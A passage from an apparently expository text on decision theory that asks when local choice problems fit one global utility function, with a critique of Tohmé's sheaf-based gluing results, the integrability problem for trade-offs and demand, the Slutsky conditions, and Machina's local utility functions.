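Sometimes two domains have no options in common, but the agent can still compare options across them. For example, one set of gambles might involve travelling by car and another travelling by bus, with different causes of delay. Each gamble is as good as some certain travel time, so the additive utilities for car gambles and for bus gambles each provide a scale for travel times. Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Combining additive representations on subsets into an overall representation*, work out when such scales can be combined.

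The test compares midpoints. Suppose an agent values a gamble with three possible payments at the average of those payments. Then she finds (9, 6, 0) as good as 5 for certain, (6, 6, 0) as good as 4, (9, 3, 0) as good as 4, and (6, 3, 0) as good as 3. Replacing the 9 with a 6 takes her from 5 to 4 in one case and from 4 to 3 in the other, so 4 is halfway between 3 and 5 on this scale.

Now suppose that when the same three events appear in a different order, she averages the square roots of the payments and squares the result. Then (36, 0, 0) is as good as a sure payment of 4, and (27, 0, 0) is as good as a sure 3. If we increase the second payment from 0 to about 0.65, the two gambles become as good as 5.14 and 4, so 4 is halfway between 3 and 5.14 on this scale. Both scales rank sure payments the same way, but no conversion factor makes them equal, so the utilities don't join even though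 there is no loop.

*Tradeoff consistency* rules this out by requiring that a midpoint measured in one domain also be the midpoint in every other. Bleichrodt and colleagues prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient for a joint utility that is additive within each domain. They assume that the scales are continuous, that every gamble is as good as some certain outcome, and that some common outcome is as good as a gamble in every domain, where that gamble is not the domain's best. The common outcome also prevents loops of domains from producing conflicting scales, because we can use it and a slightly better outcome to match every scale to the same chosen scale. The midpoints then ensure that the scales agree everywhere else.

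When the overlaps are large enough, tradeoff consistency holds automatically. In 1996 Chew Soo Hong and Wakker studied domains that differ in which events have the better outcomes. Two neighbouring domains share all the gambles in which two events have the same outcome. That outcome and the outcomes of the other events can still vary, so additive utilities on the shared gambles are unique up to the choice of zeros and unit. The two local utilities must therefore match there.

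Additive utilities can also differ from slice to slice. In *Quasi-separable preferences*, Qin and Rommeswinkel (2024) extend their work on utilities of the form f(x, z) + g(y, z) to domains that don't contain every combination and to more than three goods.

Like Maria's three lines, many local problems don't contain even a small box of options, so the theorem about open domains doesn't apply to them. For example, the shares of a portfolio have to add up to 1, so an investor can't change one share while keeping the others fixed. *Additive representations on a simplex* (2022) points out that existing characterisations of additive utility all require a domain with an interior.

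## Tohmé's sheaf construction and its proofs

We can join local utility functions only if we know them. Fernando Tohmé has tried to do without them by gluing together the local solutions instead. In *Local and global optima in decision-making*, Tohmé, Caterina and Gangle (2017) set out to reconstruct an agent's global choices from the solutions to local problems, using sheaf theory. Tohmé published a version of the construction in 2023 and another in 2025, which has more proofs and a way to approximate the unknown utility function. The problem in these papers is almost exactly how to get from separate local optimisation problems to one global function, so their proofs are worth checking in detail. Most of the main results are false as stated, but some of the ideas can be kept.

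### How the construction works

Tohmé describes a local problem k by its domain Dₖ, a continuous utility function uₖ on Dₖ, and the set Xₖ of options in Dₖ that maximise uₖ. Each domain is closed and bounded and lies in a linear subspace of the space of options, such as the line on which every variable except the first is zero. One problem is part of another if its domain lies inside the other's and the two utility functions are equal on the smaller domain.

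The 2025 paper then connects global points to local ones in three steps:

1. Take any point x in the whole space and project it onto the subspace of problem k. Then find the point of Dₖ closest to this projection, and call it Γₖ(x).
2. Call x *compatible* with problem k if Γₖ(x) is one of the local solutions, and let Fₖ be the set of all compatible points.
3. Take the points that belong to every Fₖ.

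Tohmé's central claim is that these sets glue, meaning that the points compatible with every local problem are exactly those compatible with one combined problem, whose domain is the union of the local domains and whose utility function agrees with every uₖ.

The paper illustrates the method with the function

U(x, y) = 3 − x² − y² + 2y + x,

where x and y are between 0 and 1. In the first local problem, y is 0 and the agent maximises 3 − x² + x, so she chooses x = 1/2. In the second, x is 0 and she maximises 3 − y² + 2y, so she chooses y = 1. Within the square, the points compatible with the first solution form the line x = 1/2, and those compatible with the second form the line y = 1. The lines cross at (1/2, 1), where U has its maximum of 4.25.

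The method gives the right answer here, but this doesn't follow from the gluing theorem. The two local domains are edges of the square, and (1/2, 1) is on neither. The theorem's combined problem covers only these two edges, and its solution is (0, 1), where U is 4.

### What the map Γ measures

Γ finds the closest option, which may not be the best one. By Pythagoras' theorem, the point of Dₖ closest to the projection of x is also the point of Dₖ closest to x. So x is compatible with a local solution when no other option in that problem is closer to x. This means an agent whose utility is minus the squared distance from x could have made the same choice.

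The compatible points are therefore best understood as possible *ideal points*. If a point is compatible with every local problem, the utility function that peaks there and falls off equally in all directions rationalises every local solution. Checking for such a point is a valid test, but only for utility functions of this form.

The paper's other two-dimensional example shows what goes wrong when we treat the compatible points as global solutions. In the small problem, x is between 0 and 1, y is 0 and utility is x, so the agent chooses (1, 0). In the large problem, utility is x + 2y and x + y is between 0 and 1. As printed, this domain is an infinite strip on which utility has no maximum, so we also have to require that x and y aren't negative. The agent then chooses (0, 1).

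Under Proposition 1 of the paper, any point compatible with a problem is also compatible with every problem inside it. The small problem is inside the large one, but (0, 1) is compatible only with the large one. The projection of (0, 1) onto the x-axis is (0, 0), which is in the small domain, so Γ gives (0, 0) rather than the local solution (1, 0). The paper lists the result as (1, 0), which contradicts its own definition.

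The proposition fails because an agent's favourite from a large set doesn't determine her favourite from a smaller set that excludes it. The proposition is true if each problem has a single solution and the large problem's solution is available in the small one.

Some points are compatible with both problems, for example (1, 2). Its projection onto the x-axis is (1, 0), and the closest point to it in the large domain is (0, 1). The agent can't choose (1, 2), because its coordinates add up to 3, but it can be the agent's ideal point, since the function −(x − 1)² − (y − 2)² rationalises both choices. To get the global solution, we still have to find the feasible option closest to the ideal point, which is (0, 1).

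The gluing theorem relies on Proposition 1 for one direction, and the other direction fails too. Tohmé argues that if a point leads to the best option in each local problem, it must also lead to the best option in the combined problem. This doesn't follow, because the best option in a local problem may not be the best in the combined one. Suppose the local domains are the same two edges of the square, with utility x on one and 2y on the other. The functions agree at the corner where the edges meet. The local solutions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the second has higher utility. The point (2, 1) is compatible with both local problems, but the closest option to it on the two edges together is (1, 0), which isn't the best one.

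Distance also depends on the units. Suppose Maria's wage is 10 euros an hour, and a local problem contains the plans that pay her at this rate. If we measure time in hours, the plan closest to receiving 100 euros for no work is about 99 euros for 9.9 hours of work. If we measure it in minutes, the closest plan is about 2.70 euros for 16 minutes, even though Maria's preferences haven't changed.

### The 2023 version

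Tohmé's 2023 paper defines Γₖ(x) as the closest local solution to x, rather than the closest point in the domain. This avoids the counterexample to Proposition 1, but it makes compatibility trivial. Γ always returns a local solution, so every point in the space is compatible with every local problem, whatever the agent chose.

The paper's example uses the function 3 − 2x² − y² − 3z² and two circles on a sphere of radius 1. On the first circle, the function is largest at (0, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 0). On the second, it is largest at approximately (0.58, 0.79, 0.21) and the opposite point. A table in the paper marks each pair as compatible only with its own circle, but under the paper's definition, all four points are compatible with both circles.

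Two circles don't cover a sphere, so the example also fails the paper's condition for gluing, which requires the local domains to cover the global one. The global solutions are the same as the first circle's only because that circle happens to pass through the best points on the sphere.

### When the variables interact

Proposition 3 of the 2025 paper says that if U is strictly concave and each local utility is its restriction, then Γ takes the global optimum to every local solution. Adding a single term to the first example is enough to refute this. Let

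U(x, y) = 3 − x² − y² + 2y + x + xy

on the same square. The new term is zero on both edges, so the local solutions are still x = 1/2 and y = 1. U is still strictly concave, but its maximum is now at (1, 1), where it equals 5. The projection of (1, 1) onto the x-axis is (1, 0), and the local solution there is (1/2, 0). Gluing the local solutions gives (1/2, 1), where U is only 4.75.

In the proof, Tohmé assumes that the local option closest to the global optimum is also the best local option, which is false with the xy term.

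In Proposition 4, Tohmé claims only that the glued point approximates the global optimum, and gives conditions under which it is unique. But the approximation can be worse than leaving every variable at 0. In the earlier three-variable example with c = 1.5, the agent solves for each variable with the other two at 0 and gets 2.5 each time. Setting all three to 2.5 gives her a utility of about −16.9, whereas leaving them all at 0 gives −7.5.

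The paper also shows that the glued point maximises U if the agent can combine any option in one problem with any option in the others, the problems concern separate variables, and U is the sum of their utilities. This result is correct, and it is a special case of combining local optima under weak separability.

Even with an additive utility, the method can fail if a local problem changes several variables together. Suppose U = −(x − 1/2)² − 10(y − 1)², and one local problem requires y = 0 while the other requires y = x. The solution to the first is x = 1/2, and the solution to the second is x = y = 21/22, or about 0.95. The only point that projects onto both solutions is about (0.5, 1.41), which is outside the square, while the true optimum is (0.5, 1). If the two terms of U had equal weights, gluing would have given the right answer, because utility would depend only on the distance from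 the optimum.

Proposition 4 also sensibly requires the local problems to be informative. If no local problem lets Maria's working hours vary, we can't infer her best working hours from her local solutions. However, Tohmé formalises this by requiring the local solutions, as vectors, to be linearly independent and to span the space. If an agent chooses zero in one problem, her solutions can't be linearly independent, even though that choice is informative. The condition should apply instead to the subspaces in which the problems lie.

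### Polynomial approximations

When only a few local solutions are known, Tohmé suggests building an approximate utility function V out of polynomials. The subspaces of the local problems divide the space into pieces. Some pieces belong to one subspace only, some to several, and one contains everything outside all the subspaces. On each piece, V is a polynomial of the lowest degree that puts maxima at the local solutions, and the polynomials must agree where pieces meet. The agent revises V after each new problem.

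But the pieces can't have different polynomials. Suppose the two local problems lie on the x-axis and the y-axis of the plane. Every point on an axis is a limit of points off the axes, where V equals a single polynomial. Since V is continuous, it must equal the same polynomial on the axes too. The same is true in any number of dimensions, so V is one ordinary polynomial. Allowing a different polynomial in each quadrant would avoid this, but Tohmé's definition has only one outside the subspaces.

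Some of the rules for choosing the polynomials also conflict. If two planes meet in a line that contains no local solution, V should be constant on that line. If each plane contains one local solution in the interior of its domain, V should be quadratic with a single peak on each plane. But a quadratic with a single peak curves downwards along every line in the plane, so V can't be constant on the line where the planes meet.

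Tohmé uses a *Gröbner basis* to pick one function from the many that remain. This is a finite set of functions that we can multiply by polynomials and add together to build all the others. V is the sum of the functions in the basis. However, Tohmé finds a basis for the set of all continuous functions made of polynomial pieces, including those with maxima in the wrong places. For example, if a function has its maxima at the local solutions, the set also contains its negative, which has minima there. V therefore doesn't depend on the local solutions. Since the functions in the set are ordinary polynomials, the constant function 1 is a basis by itself. V is then 1 everywhere, and every option maximises it.

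Looking directly for the lowest-degree polynomial that fits the local solutions is more natural, but it doesn't determine the global optimum either. The functions with and without the xy term are both quadratic and fit the same local solutions, but one has its maximum at (1, 1) and the other at (1/2, 1).

Tohmé's claims about the degree are also wrong. Theorem 1 equates the highest degree needed on an intersection of subspaces with the highest number of local maxima there. Two maxima would then need degree 2, but Proposition 6 gives a minimum of 3. With one variable, the correct minimum is 4. A polynomial with n maxima inside an interval has at least n − 1 minima, one between each pair of neighbouring maxima. Its slope is zero at 2n − 1 or more points, so the slope has degree at least 2n − 1 and the polynomial has degree at least 2n. For example, −(x² − 1)² has degree 4 and maxima at −1 and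 1. Each extra maximum therefore raises the minimum degree by two, whereas Proposition 8 gives an increase of at most one.

With more variables, the degree can be lower than 2n. The function −(x² − 1)² − (y² − 1)² has four maxima and only degree 4. But Oliveira (2025), in a published review of the paper, warns that the number of coefficients tends to explode in medium and large problems. A general polynomial of degree 4 in 30 variables has 46,376 coefficients.

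### Finding the optimum by adding problems

Theorem 3 is the most ambitious result in the 2025 paper. If the subspaces of the local problems together cover the whole space, and U is strictly concave, then after enough problems one of the maxima of V should be exactly the global optimum. Tohmé concludes that an agent could find the optimum even by searching blindly, as long as her problems cover every possibility.

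The paper considers finitely many local problems, and finitely many smaller subspaces can't cover a real vector space. In the plane, for example, any finite set of lines through the origin leaves gaps. *Covering Numbers in Linear Algebra* (Clark, 2012) gives a short proof for any number of dimensions. Suppose that finitely many subspaces did cover the space, and discard any that the others make unnecessary. Choose a remaining subspace W, a point u that is in W but in none of the others, and a point v outside W. Now consider the line of points v + tu, for real t.

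The line never meets W, because if v + tu were in W, then v would be too. It meets each of the other subspaces at most once, because a subspace that contained two points of the line would also contain u. So the subspaces cover only finitely many points of the line, which has infinitely many.

The assumption of Theorem 3 can therefore hold only if one of the subspaces is the whole space. One of the "local" problems then lets every variable change. If its domain includes the global optimum, solving it finds that optimum without any gluing.

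Allowing an endless sequence of problems doesn't help if the number of variables is finite. Khare (2008), in *Vector spaces as unions of proper subspaces*, argues that each smaller subspace has zero volume, and so does the union of any sequence of them. All the lines through the origin cover the plane, but we can't list them in a sequence. Tohmé's proof uses compactness to reduce the cover to a finite one, but this requires the covering sets to be open, and smaller subspaces aren't.

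A weaker claim is true of the first example, the one without the xy term. The agent can get as close as she likes to the maximum if she solves the problem along more and more lines through the origin, keeps the best solution so far, and chooses lines that eventually come close to every direction. She gets a utility of 3.25 on the x-axis, 4 on the y-axis and 4.125 on the diagonal y = x. She reaches the maximum of 4.25 only on the line y = 2x, which passes through (1/2, 1). But this is a search rather than a reconstruction. She must compare utilities between problems, and the number of lines she needs grows very quickly with the number of variables.

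Tohmé also posted the 2025 paper on the publishing platform Qeios, where its reviews also appear. Sharma (2025) wrote that the proofs are correct and asked only for a full stop to be fixed. Zheng (2025) asked for more about previous research on reconstructing preferences and about possible applications. Oliveira called the mathematical basis robust. None of these reviewers mentions the problems described here, although most of the counterexamples take only a few lines to check.

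### Context and earlier problems as obstacles

The idea behind the 2017 paper doesn't depend on these proofs. Tohmé and colleagues suggest that a failure of gluing may distinguish behavioural from classical decision theory. In classical theory, the agent's solution to a problem doesn't depend on context, but in behavioural theories it often does, which can prevent the local solutions from fitting together.

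In *Towards a Categorical Treatment of Economics*, Tohmé explains this with two sequences of problems that end in the same problem. If the solutions glue, the agent must solve the last problem the same way after either sequence. This can be seen without sheaf theory, because the options that maximise a function on a given set depend only on the function and the set. So if the agent's set of best options depends on the earlier problems, no single utility function on the options can account for both sets.

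Tohmé gives two examples of theories in which this happens. The first is *prospect theory*, by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. Suppose Maria can have either two extra free hours or 30 extra euros. Gaining either one raises her utility by 2 units, but losing either one lowers it by 4. If she starts with the free hours, swapping them for the money would change her utility by 2 − 4 = −2, so she keeps the hours. If she starts with the money, she keeps it for the same reason. No single ranking of the two options can explain both choices, because it would have to put each option strictly above the other. A utility function could still fit both choices if it included her starting point as a variable.

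The second is *case-based decision theory*, by Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, in which an agent uses her memory of similar problems to decide what to do. Two people with different memories may then solve the same problem differently, and so may one person at different times. This rules out a fixed utility function over actions, such as taking the train or flying, but not one over results, such as arriving on time, because her memories may have changed only what she expects each action to lead to. So her choices can depend on earlier problems even if she has a global utility function.

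A lack of context effects doesn't guarantee a global utility function either. Maria's cycle of strict preferences over plans a, b and c rules one out even if her answer to each problem never changes.

Choices can fail to glue even when a global utility function exists, which is a reason to glue rankings or utility functions instead. Zeng and Zahn (2015), in *Contextuality and the Weak Axiom in the Theory of Choice*, label each option as chosen or not chosen, and ask whether one set of labels works for every menu. Suppose an agent chooses a from {a, b} and b from {b, c}. She rejects b in one menu and chooses it in the other, so no single label works for b, and these choices count as contextual. But ranking a above b and b above c explains both choices.

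## Recovering utility from marginal trade-offs

If we knew an agent's marginal trade-offs at every bundle she might hold, we would know more than we can learn from her choices. At each bundle, she faces a local problem of deciding which small trades to accept. We want to know whether one utility function accounts for all these decisions.

Suppose Maria holds x kilos of rice, y of beans and z of cheese. Let g = (g₁, g₂, g₃) be the values she places on a little more of each. If g₁ is twice g₂, she would give up a gram of rice for anything more than two grams of beans. Only the ratios matter, so doubling all three values changes nothing. She accepts a small trade (dx, dy, dz) if

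g₁dx + g₂dy + g₃dz > 0,

and is indifferent if the sum is zero. The neutral trades at each bundle therefore form a plane perpendicular to g.

If Maria has a smooth utility function U, her indifference surfaces must be tangent to these planes at every bundle, so ∇U = λg, where ∇U is the vector of U's partial derivatives and λ is a positive number that may vary from bundle to bundle. Finding surfaces perpendicular to a given g is the classical form of the *integrability problem*.

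An agent with trade-offs but no utility function is an old idea in economics. *The Relationship between Consumer Theories with and without Utility Maximization* (Hosoya, 2024) describes theories from before the 1870s in which consumers compared their own exchange ratios with market prices and traded until the two matched. The marginal utilities of a utility function give such ratios, but some ratios don't come from any utility function.

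### Why three goods are harder than two

With two goods, the neutral trades at each bundle lie on a line with slope −g₁/g₂. We can start at any bundle and follow this slope to draw an indifference curve. If g doesn't change too abruptly, exactly one curve passes through each bundle, so the curves never cross, and in a small enough region we can always number them from worse to better. Hosoya proves that we can also do this for all positive amounts of the two goods if more of a good is never harmful. If the region has a hole and some goods can be harmful, an indifference curve might spiral around the hole and reach a better bundle than the one it started from.

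With three goods, many paths of neutral trades lead away from a bundle, and different paths can disagree about which bundles are equally good. The test uses the *curl* of g:

curl g = (∂g₃/∂y − ∂g₂/∂z, ∂g₁/∂z − ∂g₃/∂x, ∂g₂/∂x − ∂g₁/∂y).

If we add up g₁dx + g₂dy + g₃dz around a tiny flat loop, we get the loop's area times the component of curl g perpendicular to it. For loops in the plane of neutral trades, that component must be zero, which gives the condition

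g · curl g = 0.

The condition is necessary. If U exists, then g = μ∇U, where μ = 1/λ. The curl of a gradient is zero, so curl g = ∇μ × ∇U. A cross product is perpendicular to both of its factors, so curl g is perpendicular to ∇U and therefore to g. Conversely, by Frobenius' theorem, if g is smooth and never zero, and the condition holds everywhere, then a utility function exists around every bundle.

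First take g = (α/x, β/y, γ/z), with α, β and γ positive. Each component depends only on its own good, so the curl is zero. Integrating each component gives

U = α ln x + β ln y + γ ln z.

If g = (z, x, y), Maria values rice in proportion to her cheese, beans in proportion to her rice, and cheese in proportion to her beans. The curl is (1, 1, 1), so g · curl g = x + y + z. This is positive whenever she has any food, so no utility function fits her trade-offs, even in a small region.

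### A loop of acceptable trades

Suppose Maria starts with a kilo of each food and makes three exchanges. She makes each one in tiny steps, always at her own rate for the bundle she holds at that moment.

1. She gives up 0.5 kilos of rice for beans. A gram of rice is worth one gram of beans at first and two grams by the end, so she receives ln 2, or about 0.69 kilos.
2. She gives up those 0.69 kilos of beans for cheese and receives 0.5 × ln 1.69, or about 0.26 kilos.
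3. She gives up that cheese for rice and receives ln 1.26, or about 0.23 kilos.

She is indifferent at every step, but ends up with 0.73 kilos of rice, 1 of beans and 1 of cheese, which is 0.27 kilos less rice than she started with and no more of anything else. We could give her a small bonus at each step, so that she strictly prefers every trade, and she would still lose rice overall. If we gave her back the missing rice, she would return to her original bundle through a series of strict improvements, which no utility function allows.

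In 1950, the economist Paul Samuelson called such a consumer "easily cheated". Hosoya proves that if trade-offs don't fit any utility function, they allow a three-leg loop like this, which leaves the consumer with the same proportions of every good but less of each. He assumes that goods are never harmful and that g is *locally Lipschitz*, which limits how abruptly it can change. On each leg, she moves between mixtures of only two bundles, so the leg is a two-good problem with ordinary indifference curves. The contradiction appears only when we combine the legs, as it did with the loops of overlapping domains.

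With more than three goods, the condition must hold for every set of three. *An Equivalence Result on the Order of Differentiability in Frobenius' Theorem* (Hosoya, 2025) shows that if one good has a nonzero value at a bundle, we need to check only the sets that include that good. With ten goods, this leaves 36 sets to check instead of 120.

Trade-offs that pass the test are rare in a mathematical sense. Take the first example with α = β = γ = 1, and add εy to the value of rice. Then g · curl g = −ε/z, so the trade-offs fail the test for any nonzero ε, however small. Hosoya's 2024 paper proves that with three or more goods, the trade-offs that fit a utility function are nowhere dense, which means every region in the space of possible trade-offs contains a smaller region where none of them fit. An observer who measures Maria's trade-offs will therefore almost never find an exact fit, and must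 judge whether the misfit is larger than the likely measurement error.

This doesn't show that people lack utility functions. Maria might notice that she keeps losing rice and revise her trade-offs until the losses stop. But a modeller who gives her a utility function assumes she has already done so.

### Pareto's two conditions

Giovanni Antonelli stated the integrability condition in 1886. Vito Volterra criticised Vilfredo Pareto's treatment of the problem in a 1906 review. In the 1909 French edition of his book, Pareto tried to build a theory without the condition and connected its failure with the order in which people consume goods. *A smooth variant of the Afriat-Varian theorem* credits Eugen Slutsky with proving, in 1915, that the condition is necessary if demand comes from a utility function.

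Historians have also accused Pareto of an elementary mistake because in 1892 he required ∂g₁/∂y = ∂g₂/∂x for two goods, a case that needs no condition. Suda (2007) defends him in *Vilfredo Pareto and the Integrability Problem of Demand Functions*. At that time Pareto took marginal utilities to be real quantities and wanted to add them up to get total utility. He needed the condition for this, since the total would otherwise depend on the path.

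For example, let the marginal utilities be g = (2y, x), and suppose someone goes from one unit of each good to two. If she increases the first good and then the second, she gains 2 + 2 = 4 units of utility. If she increases the second good first, she gains 1 + 4 = 5. The total depends on the order, so these marginal utilities don't define a cardinal scale. But dividing both by xy gives (2/x, 1/y), which has the same ratio and integrates to 2 ln x + ln y, so her ranking is still consistent. Suda notes that in the last part of the same series of papers, Pareto correctly said that for ordinal utility the two-good equation needs no condition.

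### From trade-offs to demand

An observer usually sees purchases instead of trade-offs. If Maria buys some of every good, her trade-offs at the bundle she buys must match the prices, so we could use her purchases to find g. In 1971, Leonid Hurwicz and Hirofumi Uzawa recovered utility more directly from a *demand function*, which gives the amount xᵢ(p, m) of each good i that she buys at any prices p and income m. They used the income she would need to stay equally well off as prices change.

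Let e(p) be the least money that keeps her as well off as she was at some initial prices and income. If she buys 3 kilos of rice and the price rises by a cent, she needs about 3 cents more. She could save a little by rearranging her purchases, but for a small price change this saving is negligible. So

∂e/∂pᵢ = xᵢ(p, e(p)), for every good i,

and e equals her initial income at the initial prices.

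Border (2003), in *The "Integrability Problem"*, turns this equation into a recipe for recovering utility. Suppose that when tickets to the swimming pool cost p euros, Maria goes 10 − 5p times a month and spends the rest of her income, m, on other things. (We assume that tickets cost less than 2 euros and that she can afford this many.) The recipe has four steps:

1. Solve the equation e′ = 10 − 5p. If she starts with price p and income m, then at a price q she needs m + 10(q − p) − 2.5(q² − p²) euros to be equally well off.
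2. Fix a reference price, say q = 1. The amount she needs is then m + 7.5 − 10p + 2.5p², which ranks all combinations of price and income.
3. Find the price and income at which she would choose x visits and y euros of other spending. These are p = (10 − x)/5 and m = y + px.
4. Substitute these into the amount from the second step. The result is U(x, y) = y − (10 − x)²/10 + 7.5.

We can check the answer by maximising U. Another visit is worth (10 − x)/5 euros to her, and she stops when this equals the ticket price, which gives x = 10 − 5p. From the first step, we can also calculate that if the price rises from 1 euro to 1.40, she needs an extra 1.60 euros a month to be as well off as before.

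Although this U is measured in euros, it is still only ordinal, because changing the reference price generally gives a different function with the same ranking.

### What the Slutsky matrix guarantees

With several prices, the equation for e may have no solution. The test uses the *Slutsky matrix*, whose entries are

σᵢⱼ = ∂xᵢ/∂pⱼ + xⱼ ∂xᵢ/∂m.

The term σᵢⱼ is how much Maria's purchases of good i change when the price of good j rises and she receives enough money to stay equally well off. Differentiating the equation for e shows that σᵢⱼ = ∂²e/∂pᵢ∂pⱼ. Since the order of differentiation doesn't matter, the matrix of these terms must be symmetric.

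Suppose Maria goes to the pool 10 − 2p + q times a month and to the gym 10 − 2q times, where p and q are the ticket prices in euros. Income affects neither number. Gym prices affect her visits to the pool, but pool prices don't affect her visits to the gym, so the matrix of price effects isn't symmetric. Both prices then rise from 1 to 2 euros. If the pool's price rises first, she needs 8 euros to compensate for that increase and 7 for the gym's, or 15 in total. If the gym's price rises first, she needs 7 and then 9, or 16 in total. The final prices are the same in both cases, so no single amount keeps her equally well off, and no utility function fits her demand.

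Symmetry ensures that the equation for e has a solution, at least near the initial prices. It is the condition on demand that corresponds to g · curl g = 0. Samuelson showed in 1950 that when both g and demand are differentiable, the matrix that tests trade-offs is the inverse of part of the Slutsky matrix. With two goods, symmetry holds automatically if the consumer spends her whole income and her demand depends only on relative prices and real income.

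The matrix must also be *negative semidefinite*, which means that Σᵢⱼσᵢⱼvᵢvⱼ is at most zero for all numbers v₁, …, vₙ. In particular, a compensated rise in a good's price never increases purchases of that good. Negative semidefiniteness makes e concave and ensures that each purchase is the best she could afford.

To see why symmetry isn't enough, suppose she goes to the pool 10 + 5p times, so she goes more often as the price p rises. There is only one equation to solve, and the recipe gives U = y + (x − 10)²/10, plus a constant. But on a fixed budget, her trade-off equals the price at x = 10 + 5p, which *minimises* U.

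These two conditions also matter to an agent who knows only her trade-offs at the bundle she currently holds. Hosoya's 2024 paper considers a consumer who keeps making small improvements within her budget. If her trade-offs come from a utility function and her preferences are convex, she settles at her best bundle whichever improvements she chooses, as long as her path stays away from the edges of the space. She might keep returning to the same bundles if no utility function underlies her trade-offs, and without convexity, a bundle where her trade-offs match the prices may not be the best one nearby.

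Testing symmetry is difficult when each person appears in the data only once. *Untestability of Average Slutsky Symmetry* (2025) shows that populations with different average Slutsky matrices can produce the same distribution of purchases at every set of prices and incomes, so the distribution alone isn't enough to determine whether the average matrix is symmetric. However, *Nonparametric Testability of Slutsky Symmetry* (2025) shows that if everyone's matrix is symmetric, then among people who buy the same amounts of two goods, each good's price must have the same average effect on purchases of the other.

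Even a symmetric Slutsky matrix doesn't prove that an agent maximises utility exactly. In *Choice at Finite Capacity* (2026), an agent with limited capacity to process information chooses partly at random, yet the Slutsky matrix of her average purchases is symmetric and negative semidefinite. In an example with normally distributed choices, her capacity affects how widely her purchases vary but not this matrix.

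### How smooth demand has to be

Hurwicz and Uzawa assumed that the consumer spends her whole income, that demand is differentiable everywhere, and that the Slutsky matrix is symmetric and negative semidefinite at all prices and incomes. They also bounded how fast purchases can change with income, which they needed to solve the equation for e at all prices and not just nearby ones. Under these conditions, they proved that a utility function exists on the set of bundles the consumer buys at some prices and income.

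Ordinary demand can violate the assumption of differentiability. Someone with the utility function √x + y, facing prices of 1 for both goods, buys only the first good until her income reaches 1/4, and spends everything above that on the second. Her demand has a kink where she starts buying the second good. Hosoya (2022), in *Non-Smooth Integrability Theory*, recovers the correct ranking from this demand function. His theorem only requires demand to be locally Lipschitz and the Slutsky matrix to be symmetric and negative semidefinite except on a set of zero volume. It also doesn't need Hurwicz and Uzawa's bound on income effects.

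Continuity alone would be too weak to determine the consumer's ranking. In 1977, Mas-Colell found a continuous demand function that can arise from two continuous utility functions that rank bundles differently. Hosoya's conditions rule out this ambiguity for the bundles that the consumer buys. But if she always buys equal amounts of two goods, her purchases give no direct evidence of her preferences between bundles with unequal amounts.

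Hosoya's results also help with estimated demand, which is never exact. If the estimates approach the true demand function, the recovered utility functions approach the true one, provided that the demand functions cover all positive bundles and the utilities are continuous there. Convergence can fail for bundles that lack one of the goods. In one of his examples, the recovered utility of such a bundle is always 1/2, but its true utility is about 0.71.

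Hosoya's 2025 paper, revised in 2026, proves a parallel result for trade-offs. If g is locally Lipschitz, the integrability condition holds almost everywhere if and only if every bundle has a region around it with a suitable utility function. However, this function may be less smooth than expected. Gérard Debreu originally claimed that a continuously differentiable g that satisfies the condition has a twice continuously differentiable utility function, but he later gave a counterexample. The indifference surfaces are as smooth as he had thought, but it may be impossible to assign utility values to them smoothly enough.

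Near any bundle, the utility function is unique up to relabelling its levels. To extend this uniqueness to a whole connected region, Hosoya assumes that each indifference surface is connected. A similar condition came up in the example of Maria's job offers, where local comparisons couldn't rank two separate groups of jobs.

Kannai, Selden and Wei (2015) point out in *On Integrability and Changing Tastes* that Hurwicz and Uzawa's standard conditions also generally fail when the agent's tastes change.

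### Local utility functions for risky prospects

The agent may choose among lotteries instead of bundles. In expected utility theory, one function u of the prizes determines how she ranks all lotteries. This relies on the *independence axiom*, under which an agent who prefers lottery A to lottery B also prefers a mixture of A and any third lottery C to a mixture of B and C in the same proportions. Because people systematically violated this axiom in experiments, *Expected Utility Analysis without the Independence Axiom* (Machina, 1982) replaces it with the assumption that the agent's utility V(F) changes smoothly as the lottery F changes.

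A smooth function is approximately linear over small distances. For any lottery G close to F, we can therefore write

V(G) − V(F) ≈ the expected value of U(x; F) under G minus its expected value under F.

U(x; F) is the *local utility function* at the lottery F. Maria compares lotteries near F almost as if she were maximising the expected value of this function, but her local function may be different at another lottery. *Local utility functions* (Bardsley, 1993) emphasises that we can't use the same local function for large changes in risk.

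For example, suppose Maria values a lottery at its mean minus 0.01 times its variance, with prizes in euros. Her local utility function at a lottery with mean μ is

U(x; F) = x − 0.01x² + 0.02μx.

This function peaks at a prize of μ + 50 euros, so the peak moves as the mean changes.

We can compare two distant lotteries, F and G, by replacing F with G in small steps and adding up the changes in V. If a property of the local functions makes every step an improvement, G must be better than F. So if every local function is increasing, Maria prefers one lottery to another when it gives her at least as good a chance of exceeding every amount and a better chance of exceeding some amounts. If every local function is concave, she never prefers a riskier lottery with the same mean. *Local Utility and Multivariate Risk Aversion* extends this result to lotteries over several goods, and shows that concavity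 is necessary as well as sufficient.

Maria's local functions are all concave, but none increases everywhere. Her local function at a sure 100 euros falls for prizes above 150 euros. If we offer her a lottery with a 1 per cent chance of 300 euros and 100 euros otherwise, the mean is 102 and the variance is 396, so she values it at 98.04. She therefore prefers a sure 100 euros, even though the lottery never pays less than that.

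The local functions must also be consistent with each other, or no V exists. For them to be the exact derivatives of V, raising the probability of prize y must change U(x; F) by as much as raising the probability of x changes U(y; F). We can add any constant to each local function to achieve this. In Maria's case, both rates of change are 0.02xy. If we know each local function only up to its zero and unit, the units can vary from lottery to lottery as λ did, and a weaker condition like g · curl g = 0 applies instead.

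With three possible prizes, two probabilities determine a lottery. This is like the case of two goods, so any smooth family of local functions fits some V in a small region, as long as none of the functions values all the prizes equally. With four or more prizes, a series of small, acceptable changes in the probabilities can return Maria to her original lottery, and the local functions may then have no V in common.

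## Local problems spread over time and over uncertain states

When an agent makes one choice today and another tomorrow, today's choice also determines her options tomorrow. She can still treat each day as a local problem if she knows the value of starting the next day from each position she could reach.

Suppose Maria has three days to get to wherever she will spend New Year's Eve, and only cares where she is on the third day. Home is worth 4 to her, the coast is worth 7, and the junction town between them is worth 1. Between one day and the next she can stay put or take one train, and every train runs to or from the junction. We can fill in the value of being in each place on each day, starting from the last column:

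| Place | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Junction | 7 | 7 | 1 |
| Coast | 7 | 7 | 7 |

From the junction on day 2 she can reach all three places, and the best is worth 7. From home on day 2 she can reach only home and the junction, so the entry is 4. If she is at home on day 1, she should therefore go to the junction, even though it is the worst place to end up.

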